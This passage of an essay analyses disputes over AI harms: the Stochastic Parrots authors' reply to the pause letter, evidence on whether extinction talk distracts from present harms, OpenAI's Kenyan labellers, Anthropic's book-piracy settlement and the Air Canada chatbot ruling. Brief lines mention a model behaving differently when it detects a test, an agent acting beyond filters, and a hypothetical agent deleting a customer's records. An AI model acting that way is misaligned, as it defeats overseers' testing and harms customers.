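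DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* opens with a summary saying that harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It lists three such harms: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" for the profit of a few, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. Someone identifiable causes each harm, such as an employer who underpays workers or a company that copies a book.

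The four also argued that calling software a "powerful digital mind" exaggerates what it can do and leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text. People then trust the output too readily and hold the artefact responsible instead of its builders. The institute's call in the letter for institutions to cope with the disruptions "that AI will cause" is a better example of this than the phrase about nonhuman minds, because it names AI as the cause and leaves democracy to adjust. The four quoted it and declined to adapt to what "a few privileged individuals" decide to build. They described the race to build larger models as a series of profit-driven decisions that regulation could change.

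Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, quoted their demands. The four wanted people to always know when they are looking at synthetic media. They also wanted companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and to be accountable for what their products produce. DAIR's summary adds rules against exploitative labour practices. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that the four agreed with the letter's call for watermarks and for systems that record where media come from, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such measures.

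European Union law now requires some of the disclosure of training data that the four wanted, though OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra describes broad categories of data, which is much less than they asked for. Their dismissal of "human-competitive intelligence" as imaginary has not held up, because a system that proves new theorems competes with people at that task, even if one denies that it is a mind.

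The claim that harms follow from human acts also needs care. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss a related argument, that AI can endanger humanity only through human failings, so correcting those failings is enough. They reply that if careless delegation to an AI system counts as a human failing, then any harm from any technology eventually traces back to people, which makes the claim true but uninformative. Uuk has a stake in the dispute as an employee of the Future of Life Institute, but the objection is sound. The four largely avoid it because they say which people they mean and what duties those people should have. Their claim does not show whether a builder with those duties would know how to prevent the harm.

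### Three premises

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, gave the argument in one sentence, reprinted in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. By focusing on hypothetical and long-term risks, the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

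1. The public, newsrooms, funders and legislators have limited attention to give.
2. Talk of future non-human minds takes up some of it.
3. Present harms therefore get less attention than they otherwise would.

The conclusion does not follow without a further assumption. Let *A* be all the attention that goes to AI, *F* the part that goes to future minds, and *P* the part that goes to present harms. Then *P* = *A* − *F*, and the changes obey the same rule:

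change in *P* = change in *A* − change in *F*

Attention to extinction risk reduces attention to present harms only if it grows by more than total attention to AI does. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories a month on present harms from AI and then adds four about extinction. The paper can still run all ten if the editor takes the space from the sports pages, but only six if the technology desk has a fixed ten slots. Attention is limited in both cases. A parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill is more like the technology desk, so the argument could hold for some institutions and fail for others.

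*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a later essay in the magazine *Noema* by O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, describes how institutions become distracted from present harms. In O'Sullivan's account, philanthropists from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, fund research on AI safety, and the movement encourages its members to take jobs in government and AI labs. Young researchers go where the funding and prestige are. Executives declare that human-level AI is inevitable, and governments delay regulation to avoid holding back their own companies. Meanwhile, Amazon's warehouse workers carry devices that plan their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, and content moderators suffer trauma from the material they view to train filters.

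O'Sullivan also claims that the shift of attention is "neither accidental nor benign". This claim about motive is harder to support, and it is separate from the question of whether companies profit from talk of danger. The pause letter fits this claim poorly. O'Sullivan argues that the logic of the race rules out any genuine pause, but in 2023 many of the people warning about nonhuman minds were asking for one. The charge fits executives who warn about AI while hurrying to build it, including Musk, who signed the letter and also founds AI companies, but not signatories who had no commercial interest in AI.

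### What alarming headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the argument holds for individual people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

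Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

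The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. The adjusted P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
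| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the seven results for immediate harm should be negative. Six are positive, though only one of those is clearly different from zero. In the second study, which produced the one negative result, readers of existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, just missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study's estimate was +0.11, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45. This implies a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as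 large as 0.42. But half the participants in the second study were British and nobody in the third was, so a drop among British readers remains possible.

Participants in every group of the third study also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Reading five alarming headlines did not change this ranking.

The experiments measured concern, which is not limited in the way attention is, since a person can rate every risk a 10 but cannot read two articles at once. The first two studies also asked participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the separate ratings. Participants answered after seeing five headlines on one occasion, while the critics worry about years of coverage. The headlines also differed in the danger they described, not in whether they described AI as a mind. Freire and colleagues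 write that such language may make speculative agents vivid, but that its own contribution still needs testing.

Some risk-focused writers have read too much into the result. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reports that Hoes checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

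In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) later tested messages on 1,063 respondents to see what makes people worry about AI at all. They concluded that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They think warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. This gives both camps a practical reason to talk about present harms. It also makes it less likely that extinction talk has captured the public's attention, since its effect seems not to last.

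### Newsrooms, legislators and funders

A survey of individuals cannot show which stories an editor commissions, what a legislator puts in a bill or whom a foundation funds. The evidence is clearest for newsrooms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted coverage from 27 countries into six kinds of risk. Societal risks came first and existential risks fifth, with a small share of the total. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news stories with the academic papers behind a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT, and found that the news gave more weight to tangible harms such as misinformation. Counting stories cannot show what editors would have printed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Still, coverage of existential risk can have displaced at most an equal amount of coverage of present harms, so its small share limits the possible loss. The critics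 can point out that environmental harm, a main subject of the Stochastic Parrots paper, came last in the 27 countries.

On legislators, both sides cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Swoboda and colleagues point out that it dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. O'Sullivan grants that it mentions civil rights and labour, but says that its most forceful duties fell on developers of very large models, who had to share technical information with the government. The two descriptions are compatible. O'Sullivan's reading is more relevant to the distraction argument, which is about where governments use their power, though duties on large developers are also duties on companies.

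California's policy supports the critics' argument less. Swoboda and colleagues note that Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. He objected, among other things, that it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. British policy fits the argument better. The government set up a taskforce that O'Sullivan describes as centred on extreme, hypothetical risks, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk. They compare this to a climate summit that spends little time on habitat loss because countries can deal with local problems at home. That comparison explains a summit's agenda, but not the agenda of a permanent national body.

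The evidence on funders is the most limited. Swoboda and colleagues cite data showing that organisations working on AI ethics kept receiving money after existential risk became prominent, and that public interest in AI ethics topics held steady or grew. O'Sullivan describes growing support for safety research. These accounts can both be true if total funding grew, and neither shows what the same donors would otherwise have funded.

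### Did the talk cause the neglect?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument differently, around four effects of talk about existential risk. Critics say this talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, allows companies to steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes attention from present harms.

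Objections to the criticism are most convincing about causes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, in the period when warnings about extinction became common. ChatGPT explains both, since it attracted investors and alarmed researchers. Executives had access to politicians long before anyone asked them about superintelligence, and tobacco and energy executives used that access to play down risks.

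Swoboda and colleagues have weaker evidence on what companies talk about. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable". A company's response to a public embarrassment is little evidence of what its lobbyists ask for. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some distraction can occur. Someone worried about discrimination may want developers to remove bias from their training data, while someone worried about losing control may think that does nothing to address their concern, and engineers have limited time to work on both. On balance they find the argument largely unsupported, which is a fair verdict on the general claim but leaves room for particular cases such as Britain's.

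The letter is evidence that people can fear nonhuman minds and also hold companies to account. The institute asked AI labs to stop, which makes sense only if the labs control what they build. It also asked governments to step in if the labs refused, and it wanted liability. Swoboda and colleagues see the pause as applying the idea that humanity will have several chances to choose not to build something dangerous.

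The people who signed did not necessarily share the letter's main fear either. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), sent 143 emails to early signatories and received 37 contributions. Most of these signatories did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes in the letter, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. They worried about misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and concentrated power, and the four critics could have raised many of the same concerns. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement by technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. This was a course paper with a small, self-selected sample, so its findings cannot be generalized to all the signatories, but it does show that a letter about nonhuman minds attracted support from people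 concerned with present problems.

### Where the demands still differ

Several measures serve both camps. An auditor with access to a model can test whether it treats job applicants unfairly and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Liability makes a company pay for harm regardless of what its staff believe about AI, although it offers little protection against a catastrophe after which no lawsuit would be possible. O'Sullivan's proposals include requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and setting international limits on the most dangerous research, both close to what the letter's signatories wanted.

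The first disagreement is over which systems to regulate. The institute's pause would have applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4. Coldewey, writing about the reply, mentioned police who used Clearview AI's face-recognition product against an innocent man. Such a product could be far less powerful than GPT-4 and still ruin someone's life. The four wanted rules that apply to all the systems a company sells, not only the most advanced ones.

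The camps also want regulation to take effect at different times. A check before release may be enough for harms that come from using a product. Researchers who fear losing control of AI want checks before training, because a sufficiently capable system might do damage inside the company building it, before a rule that starts at release would apply. Many critics would see checks before training as a precaution against something imaginary.

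The two groups also differ on openness. The four asked companies to publish the architecture of their models so that outsiders could examine them. The institute wanted a way to track leaked models, which suggests it saw their spread as a danger. A published architecture lacks the trained weights needed to run the model, but it can help a competitor build a working copy. Regulators could instead give auditors confidential access, though the public would then have to rely on the auditors.

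The letter and the reply differ most on labour and data. The institute asked in its letter whether AI would take people's jobs, but demanded nothing about the pay of data workers or the use of writers' work without consent. The four counted both among the main harms. A six-month pause would have left existing products on sale and would not have changed the terms on which companies had obtained the labour and text behind them.

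## Kenyan data workers and the authors who sued Anthropic

TIME magazine investigated the Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI, and a lawsuit by three authors revealed how Anthropic had collected millions of books. These are the two groups that critics expect the word "alien" to hide. The companies needed the work of both groups, but it is much less clear that the word had anything to do with how little the public knew about them.

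### Labelling abuse for OpenAI

GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, wrote fluently but was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks, because its training text came from an internet full of them. Perrigo (2023) explains in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that even hundreds of people would have needed decades to remove such passages by hand. OpenAI instead built a separate model to detect abusive text, which it trained on labelled examples. To get the labels, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages in November 2021 to Sama, a San Francisco firm that employs labellers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Some passages described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide or torture in graphic detail.

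OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that the detector became part of ChatGPT, where it could catch toxic answers before users saw them, and said that the work also helped it remove toxic material from training data. Labelling text for the detector was a different job from rating answers in RLHF. The detector could only learn from examples that people had already labelled, and labelling them took judgement. In March 2022 a Sama employee read a story about a rape in which the victim later begins to reciprocate. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence, but the document that Perrigo saw contains no reply.

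OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers formed three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the senior ones who checked their labels could earn up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 at the time. Sama disputed the figures and put take-home pay at between $1.46 and $3.74, though it would not say which jobs paid near the top of that range. It added that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and team leaders.

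Three employees said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or two to four minutes each. Some passages were well over 1,000 words. Sama said the number was 70 passages per shift.

All four employees Perrigo interviewed said that the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene from one of the passages. They described counselling as rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time for individual and group sessions. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Four people are too small a part of the workforce to show how common such harm was. But Perrigo's evidence on pay and contracts also included payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies.

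In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. According to a billing document, some fell into OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication, and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months ahead of schedule, but managers told employees the reason was bad publicity from a TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook.

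Most of the labellers then moved to work that paid less, without the monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling the company that the work was how they provided for their families. The workers had reason to want safer conditions and better pay, but some also wanted to keep the job, which critics can miss when they describe data workers only as victims.

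### Data work after Sama

The clearest gains for workers followed TIME's investigation of Facebook rather than its investigation of OpenAI. Sama's moderators had watched videos of executions and rape for as little as $1.50 an hour. *Uncovering the Labor Exploitation That Powers AI*, in Columbia Journalism Review, credits the Facebook article with leading to a lawsuit against the company in Kenya and a successful union vote by workers. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the litigation against Facebook's owner, Meta, could go ahead. Kenyan labellers have also set up a Data Labelers Association. Sama stopped moderating content in early 2023, cutting about 200 jobs in Nairobi.

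Much data work is done through online platforms. In *The Fetish of Autonomy*, Kirk writes that workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, Scale AI and Remotasks have no labour protections and no right to bargain collectively. Ratings decide who gets the next task, so workers who are slow or complain risk losing income without being sacked. Kirk lists Kenya, the Philippines, India, Venezuela and Brazil as major centres of this work, and attributes this to weak labour law and favourable exchange rates. The essay relies on other people's research for its account of these conditions and gives few figures of its own.

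Two changes have made the Sama case less typical of how companies train the newest models. One is the demand for specialists such as those Mercor supplies. A lawyer with other clients can turn down a bad offer more easily than a labeller in Nairobi with a family to support. The other is the shift from human raters to AI graders, which could spare people from reading the worst material but could also take away their wages, and with them whatever bargaining power they had.

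Kirk considers the possibility that AI could one day do even the hidden work, and argues that the outcome would be either extreme inequality or a socialist reorganisation of the economy. Such an AI would still depend on what Marx called dead labour, the past work stored in machines, code and text. But a union can do little for people whose contribution is already finished. A property right is more useful to them, and the authors who sued Anthropic had one.

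### How Anthropic got its books

Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in unusual detail where the company got its text. In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books he knew were pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company added at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog".

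Anthropic later became uneasy about training on pirated books but kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to large publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. The company spent many millions of dollars on printed books instead. Many were second-hand, and authors earn nothing from second-hand sales. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

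Engineers picked sets of books from this library, trained models on them and compared the results. They made a working copy of each chosen book, stripped out page numbers and other clutter, and turned the text into tokens, which they copied repeatedly during training. The authors said the finished model also held compressed, nearly word-for-word copies of many books. Alsup accepted this for the purposes of the ruling.

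Anthropic came to value books like the plaintiffs' most highly because its customers wanted Claude to write as well as such authors do. Alsup accepted that the company could have trained its models without any books, but only by spending more on staff writers to produce good examples, engineers to improve bad ones, and electricity for extra training. This is the best evidence in either case for the charge of hidden labour, because the company had tested what the writers' skill was worth to its product and knew that the alternative was to pay someone else for it.

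### The ruling of June 2025

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. Alsup applied the factors separately to three uses that Anthropic had tried to treat as one.

| Factor | Copies for training | Bought books, scanned | Pirated library |
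|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup found that training on the books was "transformative", meaning that Anthropic had used them to make something different in kind. The authors did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy of their work, and Alsup noted that they could bring another case if it ever did. He found that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but for a narrower reason. Anthropic had paid for each book and replaced it with a single file that took up less space and was easier to search. For the pirated library, every factor weighed against fair use. Anthropic had meant to keep the library forever, including books it would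 never train on, and Alsup wrote that the Copyright Act has no exception for AI companies.

Alsup's reasoning on training depends partly on comparing a model to a human reader. The authors made the comparison first, arguing that training a model was like teaching a person to read and write and that they were entitled to forbid the training. Alsup answered that nobody may charge readers each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing. The authors also warned that AI would flood the market with competing books. Alsup assumed it would, but thought this complaint was no different from objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write well.

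This comparison makes the model seem familiar and helps the company. Unlike a schoolchild, Claude is a product that Anthropic owns and runs for huge numbers of customers at once, and by the time of the ruling it earned the company more than a billion dollars a year. Two days after the ruling, in a case that thirteen authors had brought against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the analogy with schoolchildren because a child who learns to write does not give everyone else the means to produce countless competing works. Chhabria still ruled for Meta. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he considered Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors needed a decisive case on market harm, and they had offered no evidence of it.

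### The price of a book

Alsup left the claims over the pirated library for trial, and the parties settled in August 2025. A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic is to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,100 each before costs. *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* (Law360) puts the lawyers' fees at roughly $101.5 million. After these fees and about $15 million for administration, close to $2,900 remains for each work, and authors often have to share that money with their publishers.

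The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) shows why both sides might prefer a settlement to a trial. At the usual minimum award for copyright infringement, $750 a work, Anthropic would have owed about $360 million for all the listed works. At the maximum of $150,000 a work, it would have owed about $72 billion. The authors could also have lost and received nothing. By April 2026, claims covered 91.3 per cent of the works, and the owners of only 1,802 works had validly opted out.

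Alsup had already ruled that training Claude on the books was lawful, so Fortune (2026) was imprecise in describing the money as compensation for using pirated books to train it. Anthropic could have owed damages for taking and keeping pirated copies. On his reasoning, a company could buy one second-hand copy of every book, train on all of them and owe the writers nothing more. The authors kept their right to sue over anything Claude produces and over Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards.

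The settlement left out many writers. A book qualified only if it had a standard book number and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. Martínez-Olguín overruled objections from people who wanted the list extended, including writers who had not registered their books. None of the settlement goes to those who wrote the forum posts, encyclopedia articles and computer code that models also learn from. According to the law professor Contreras (2026), programmers suing GitHub make a different claim, that the company stripped copyright notices from their code to train its assistant, Copilot. The trial court found no violation because Copilot's output was not identical to their programs, and the programmers have appealed. Copyright protects particular expressions, so it does little for people whose work a model has absorbed in small amounts.

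The payment for one book is roughly what a junior Sama labeller earned in a year in basic pay and the bonus for explicit content. Both groups had been almost invisible to chatbot users. The authors had a right they could enforce in court and lawyers willing to work for a share of the proceeds, while the labellers had sold their work for a wage.

### Cases still open

American courts have not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work, as Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* in early November. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) listed 138 suits at the end of August. The first federal appeal to address the question directly concerns Ross Intelligence, which built a legal search engine from training material derived from summaries owned by Thomson Reuters. The trial judge had rejected Ross's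 claim of fair use, partly because Ross competed directly with Thomson Reuters. Baker Botts said in *Third Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Ross v. Reuters* (2026) that it expected a decision in late 2026. Ross did not build a generative model, so even a clear ruling against it might not bind a company that did.

The case against OpenAI and Microsoft is closer to Anthropic's. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) announced on 24 November that both sides had filed their final arguments on fair use and that a hearing was still to come. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI points out that some authors, librarians and accessibility advocates have filed briefs supporting fair use for AI training. OpenAI also sets out its position in a blog post called "Fair use benefits everyone". That title is a small example of how a company can be hidden without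 any mention of minds, because even if everyone benefits from fair use, OpenAI and its investors benefit in a way that a librarian does not.

Music companies have won something closer to what writers are asking for. Universal Music settled with the AI music company Udio in October 2025, and Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* reports that the deal includes licences and a planned service trained only on authorised music. Artists will reportedly be able to choose whether to take part. A few large record companies control much of the recorded music that people want to hear, which makes such an agreement easier to reach than one with hundreds of thousands of authors.

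### The charge, and what did the hiding

Kirk gives the fullest version of the critics' argument, basing it on Marx's idea of commodity fetishism, in which relations between people come to look like properties of a thing. AI systems need data labellers and the existing work of writers and programmers, but executives, founders and journalists present the finished product as autonomous. The public then credits the machine with intelligence that came from people, the company keeps the profit, and layoffs begin to look like technical progress instead of an employer's decision.

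The first step is sound, and both cases support it. But Kirk goes too far in claiming that a model appears intelligent only because thousands of people have evaluated and shaped its outputs. According to Perrigo, GPT-3 was already impressive before Sama's staff labelled anything. The staff should be paid properly because their work made it fit to sell.

The weak part of this criticism is the claim that the language keeps people ignorant of the workers. Kirk objects to the word "autonomous", and other critics object to different words. In an article about a Google engineer who declared the company's chatbot LaMDA sentient in 2022, The Nation warned that claims of sentience give corporations a way to escape responsibility. Yet Google suspended the engineer, which suggests it did not welcome the claim. Portella (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of AGI?*, blames films about rebellious robots for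 distracting people from the economics of AI, and calls language models "profoundly 'human'" because they consist of layers of underpaid and pirated work. None of the three tests whether these words make readers forget the workers.

The timing of the Sama case counts against the idea that the word "alien" hid the labellers. Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, nine months before anyone drew ChatGPT's predecessor as a shoggoth and longer still before OpenAI's chief scientist wrote of an alien mind. The public did not know about the labellers because OpenAI does not name its outsourcing firms and the work took place inside another company on another continent. Employees spoke to Perrigo anonymously for fear of losing their livelihoods. Confidentiality agreements, common in outsourced data work, keep others quiet. After TIME's article about Facebook, a Lufthansa subsidiary asked Sama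 to remove the evidence of their business relationship from its website, and Sama did.

Secrecy in the lawsuit also protected Anthropic. The company gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing which data had gone into which models, then took it back in April 2025. Judge Alsup complained that Anthropic was defending its copying as necessary for training while resisting requests to show what it had trained on, and he counted the missing information against it. Some of the filings stayed sealed until January 2026. Even so, court-backed demands for documents revealed more about Claude's origins than any change of vocabulary could have.

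The Partnership on AI, an industry coalition that includes OpenAI, offers the critics a partial answer. It has suggested that poor conditions for data workers may result from efforts to hide AI's dependence on them while celebrating its efficiency. If so, the way companies talk about AI helps them keep their secrets, because people who believe that software taught itself have no reason to ask for a list of suppliers. This is plausible, but that talk is about efficiency and automation, and it would hide the workers just as well if everyone thought of AI as an ordinary machine.

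Calling AI "alien" might even have helped the authors, whom the word supposedly hides. They lost on training partly because Alsup likened the model to a reader, though they had argued that computers should not have the same freedom as people. That comparison becomes weaker the more a model's way of learning differs from a person's, so authors who want to be paid have good reason to insist that Claude is nothing like a schoolchild.

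### Made by people, and still unpredictable

Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk can accept everything that Perrigo and the court found. They reply that a system made with human labour can still behave in ways nobody intended. For example, people wrote every sentence that GPT-3 learned from, and OpenAI's engineers chose the training method, but the model still produced abuse that the company did not want. OpenAI hired Sama to help build a second system to catch it.

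Anthropic had a similar problem with books. According to the authors who sued it, its models had memorised so much that they could have reproduced whole works on request. The company placed software between the model and its customers to keep infringing text from reaching them. In both cases the makers controlled the behaviour from outside the model because training alone had not fixed it. That worked reasonably well for abuse and copied passages, which people can recognise and label. But risk-focused researchers fear conduct that nobody has thought to label in advance, or that a capable agent carries out where no filter operates.

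Portella mocks the idea that alignment is the greatest danger facing humanity. He or she relies on the claim that language models cannot reason in any meaningful sense, which was already out of date when the essay appeared in June 2026. But Portella also imagines algorithms that take over without becoming conscious and create "a planetary-scale hell on autopilot". Most risk-focused researchers would recognise this scenario, since their argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious either.

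The two concerns call for different remedies. Paying the workers in Nairobi more and licensing every book would not have made GPT-3 less likely to produce abusive text, and Anthropic could still have trained a perfectly obedient Claude on pirated books.

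## Air Canada's chatbot and California's law on blaming AI

Critics also say that calling AI autonomous shifts responsibility away from companies. Lawsuits are a direct test of this claim, because a defendant has to tell a judge why someone else should be liable for the harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected a defense close to arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and California has since banned that argument.

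### A refund for a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

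Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back, and applied for the reduced fare the day before the flight home. After almost three months of emails, an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not grant the reduced fare, so Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and argued the case without a lawyer.

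In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page, and that its contract terms protected it, though it never supplied the terms. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, noted that Air Canada did not explain the first argument. He wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. He reasoned that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

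Many people now repeat the phrase about a separate legal entity as if Air Canada had used it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), quoted a BBC article that attributes it to the airline, but the words are Rivers's own. By his account, the airline denied liability for its chatbot and its human staff alike, an argument that would have been just as weak if a ticket clerk had made the mistake. Rivers supplied the theory that such a denial would need. The case is therefore a poor example of a company blaming a strange new mind.

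Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found for Moffatt on every point. Air Canada could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should check one against the other. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, less than the $880 Moffatt had claimed, because the cheaper tickets would also have carried taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

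Business Law Today points out that a tribunal decided the case, not a court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a commentary on the case, the lawyer Sookman (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers could not know whether it was a language model or a simple script, and his reasoning did not depend on the answer. This helps future claimants, because a company cannot escape the same reasoning by installing more sophisticated software. For the same reason, the case offers little guidance on systems whose behaviour surprises their makers. Air Canada knew its own refund policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it.

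### What California forbids

Since 1 January 2026, California law has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. A bill called AB 316 added this rule as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It covers a company that trains a model, another that adapts it and a business that puts it on its website. The section defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings.

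Most other defences remain. The table returns to the invented company Acme, whose agent deleted a customer's records.

| Acme's argument | Can Acme use it? |
|---|---|
| "The agent deleted the records by itself, so we are not liable." | No |
| "The records were already corrupted before the agent started." | Yes, as evidence about the cause |
| "No reasonable developer could have foreseen this." | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
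| "The customer switched off the confirmation step." | Yes, as evidence that someone else was at fault |

Acme could use the last argument to pay less if the agent itself could take a share of the blame. Suppose the customer lost $100,000 and a jury found them 30 per cent at fault. Acme would owe $70,000. If the jury could also assign 40 per cent of the fault to the agent, Acme would owe only $30,000, and nobody would pay the agent's $40,000. The law appears to rule this out, since it allows evidence about the fault of any other "person or entity" but not the claim that the AI acted alone.

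The bill's opponents feared that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even when it was relevant to cause or foreseeability, but they did not defend the excuse itself. The Senate committee quotes TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce on this concern. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence would remain, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The Assembly's final vote was 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

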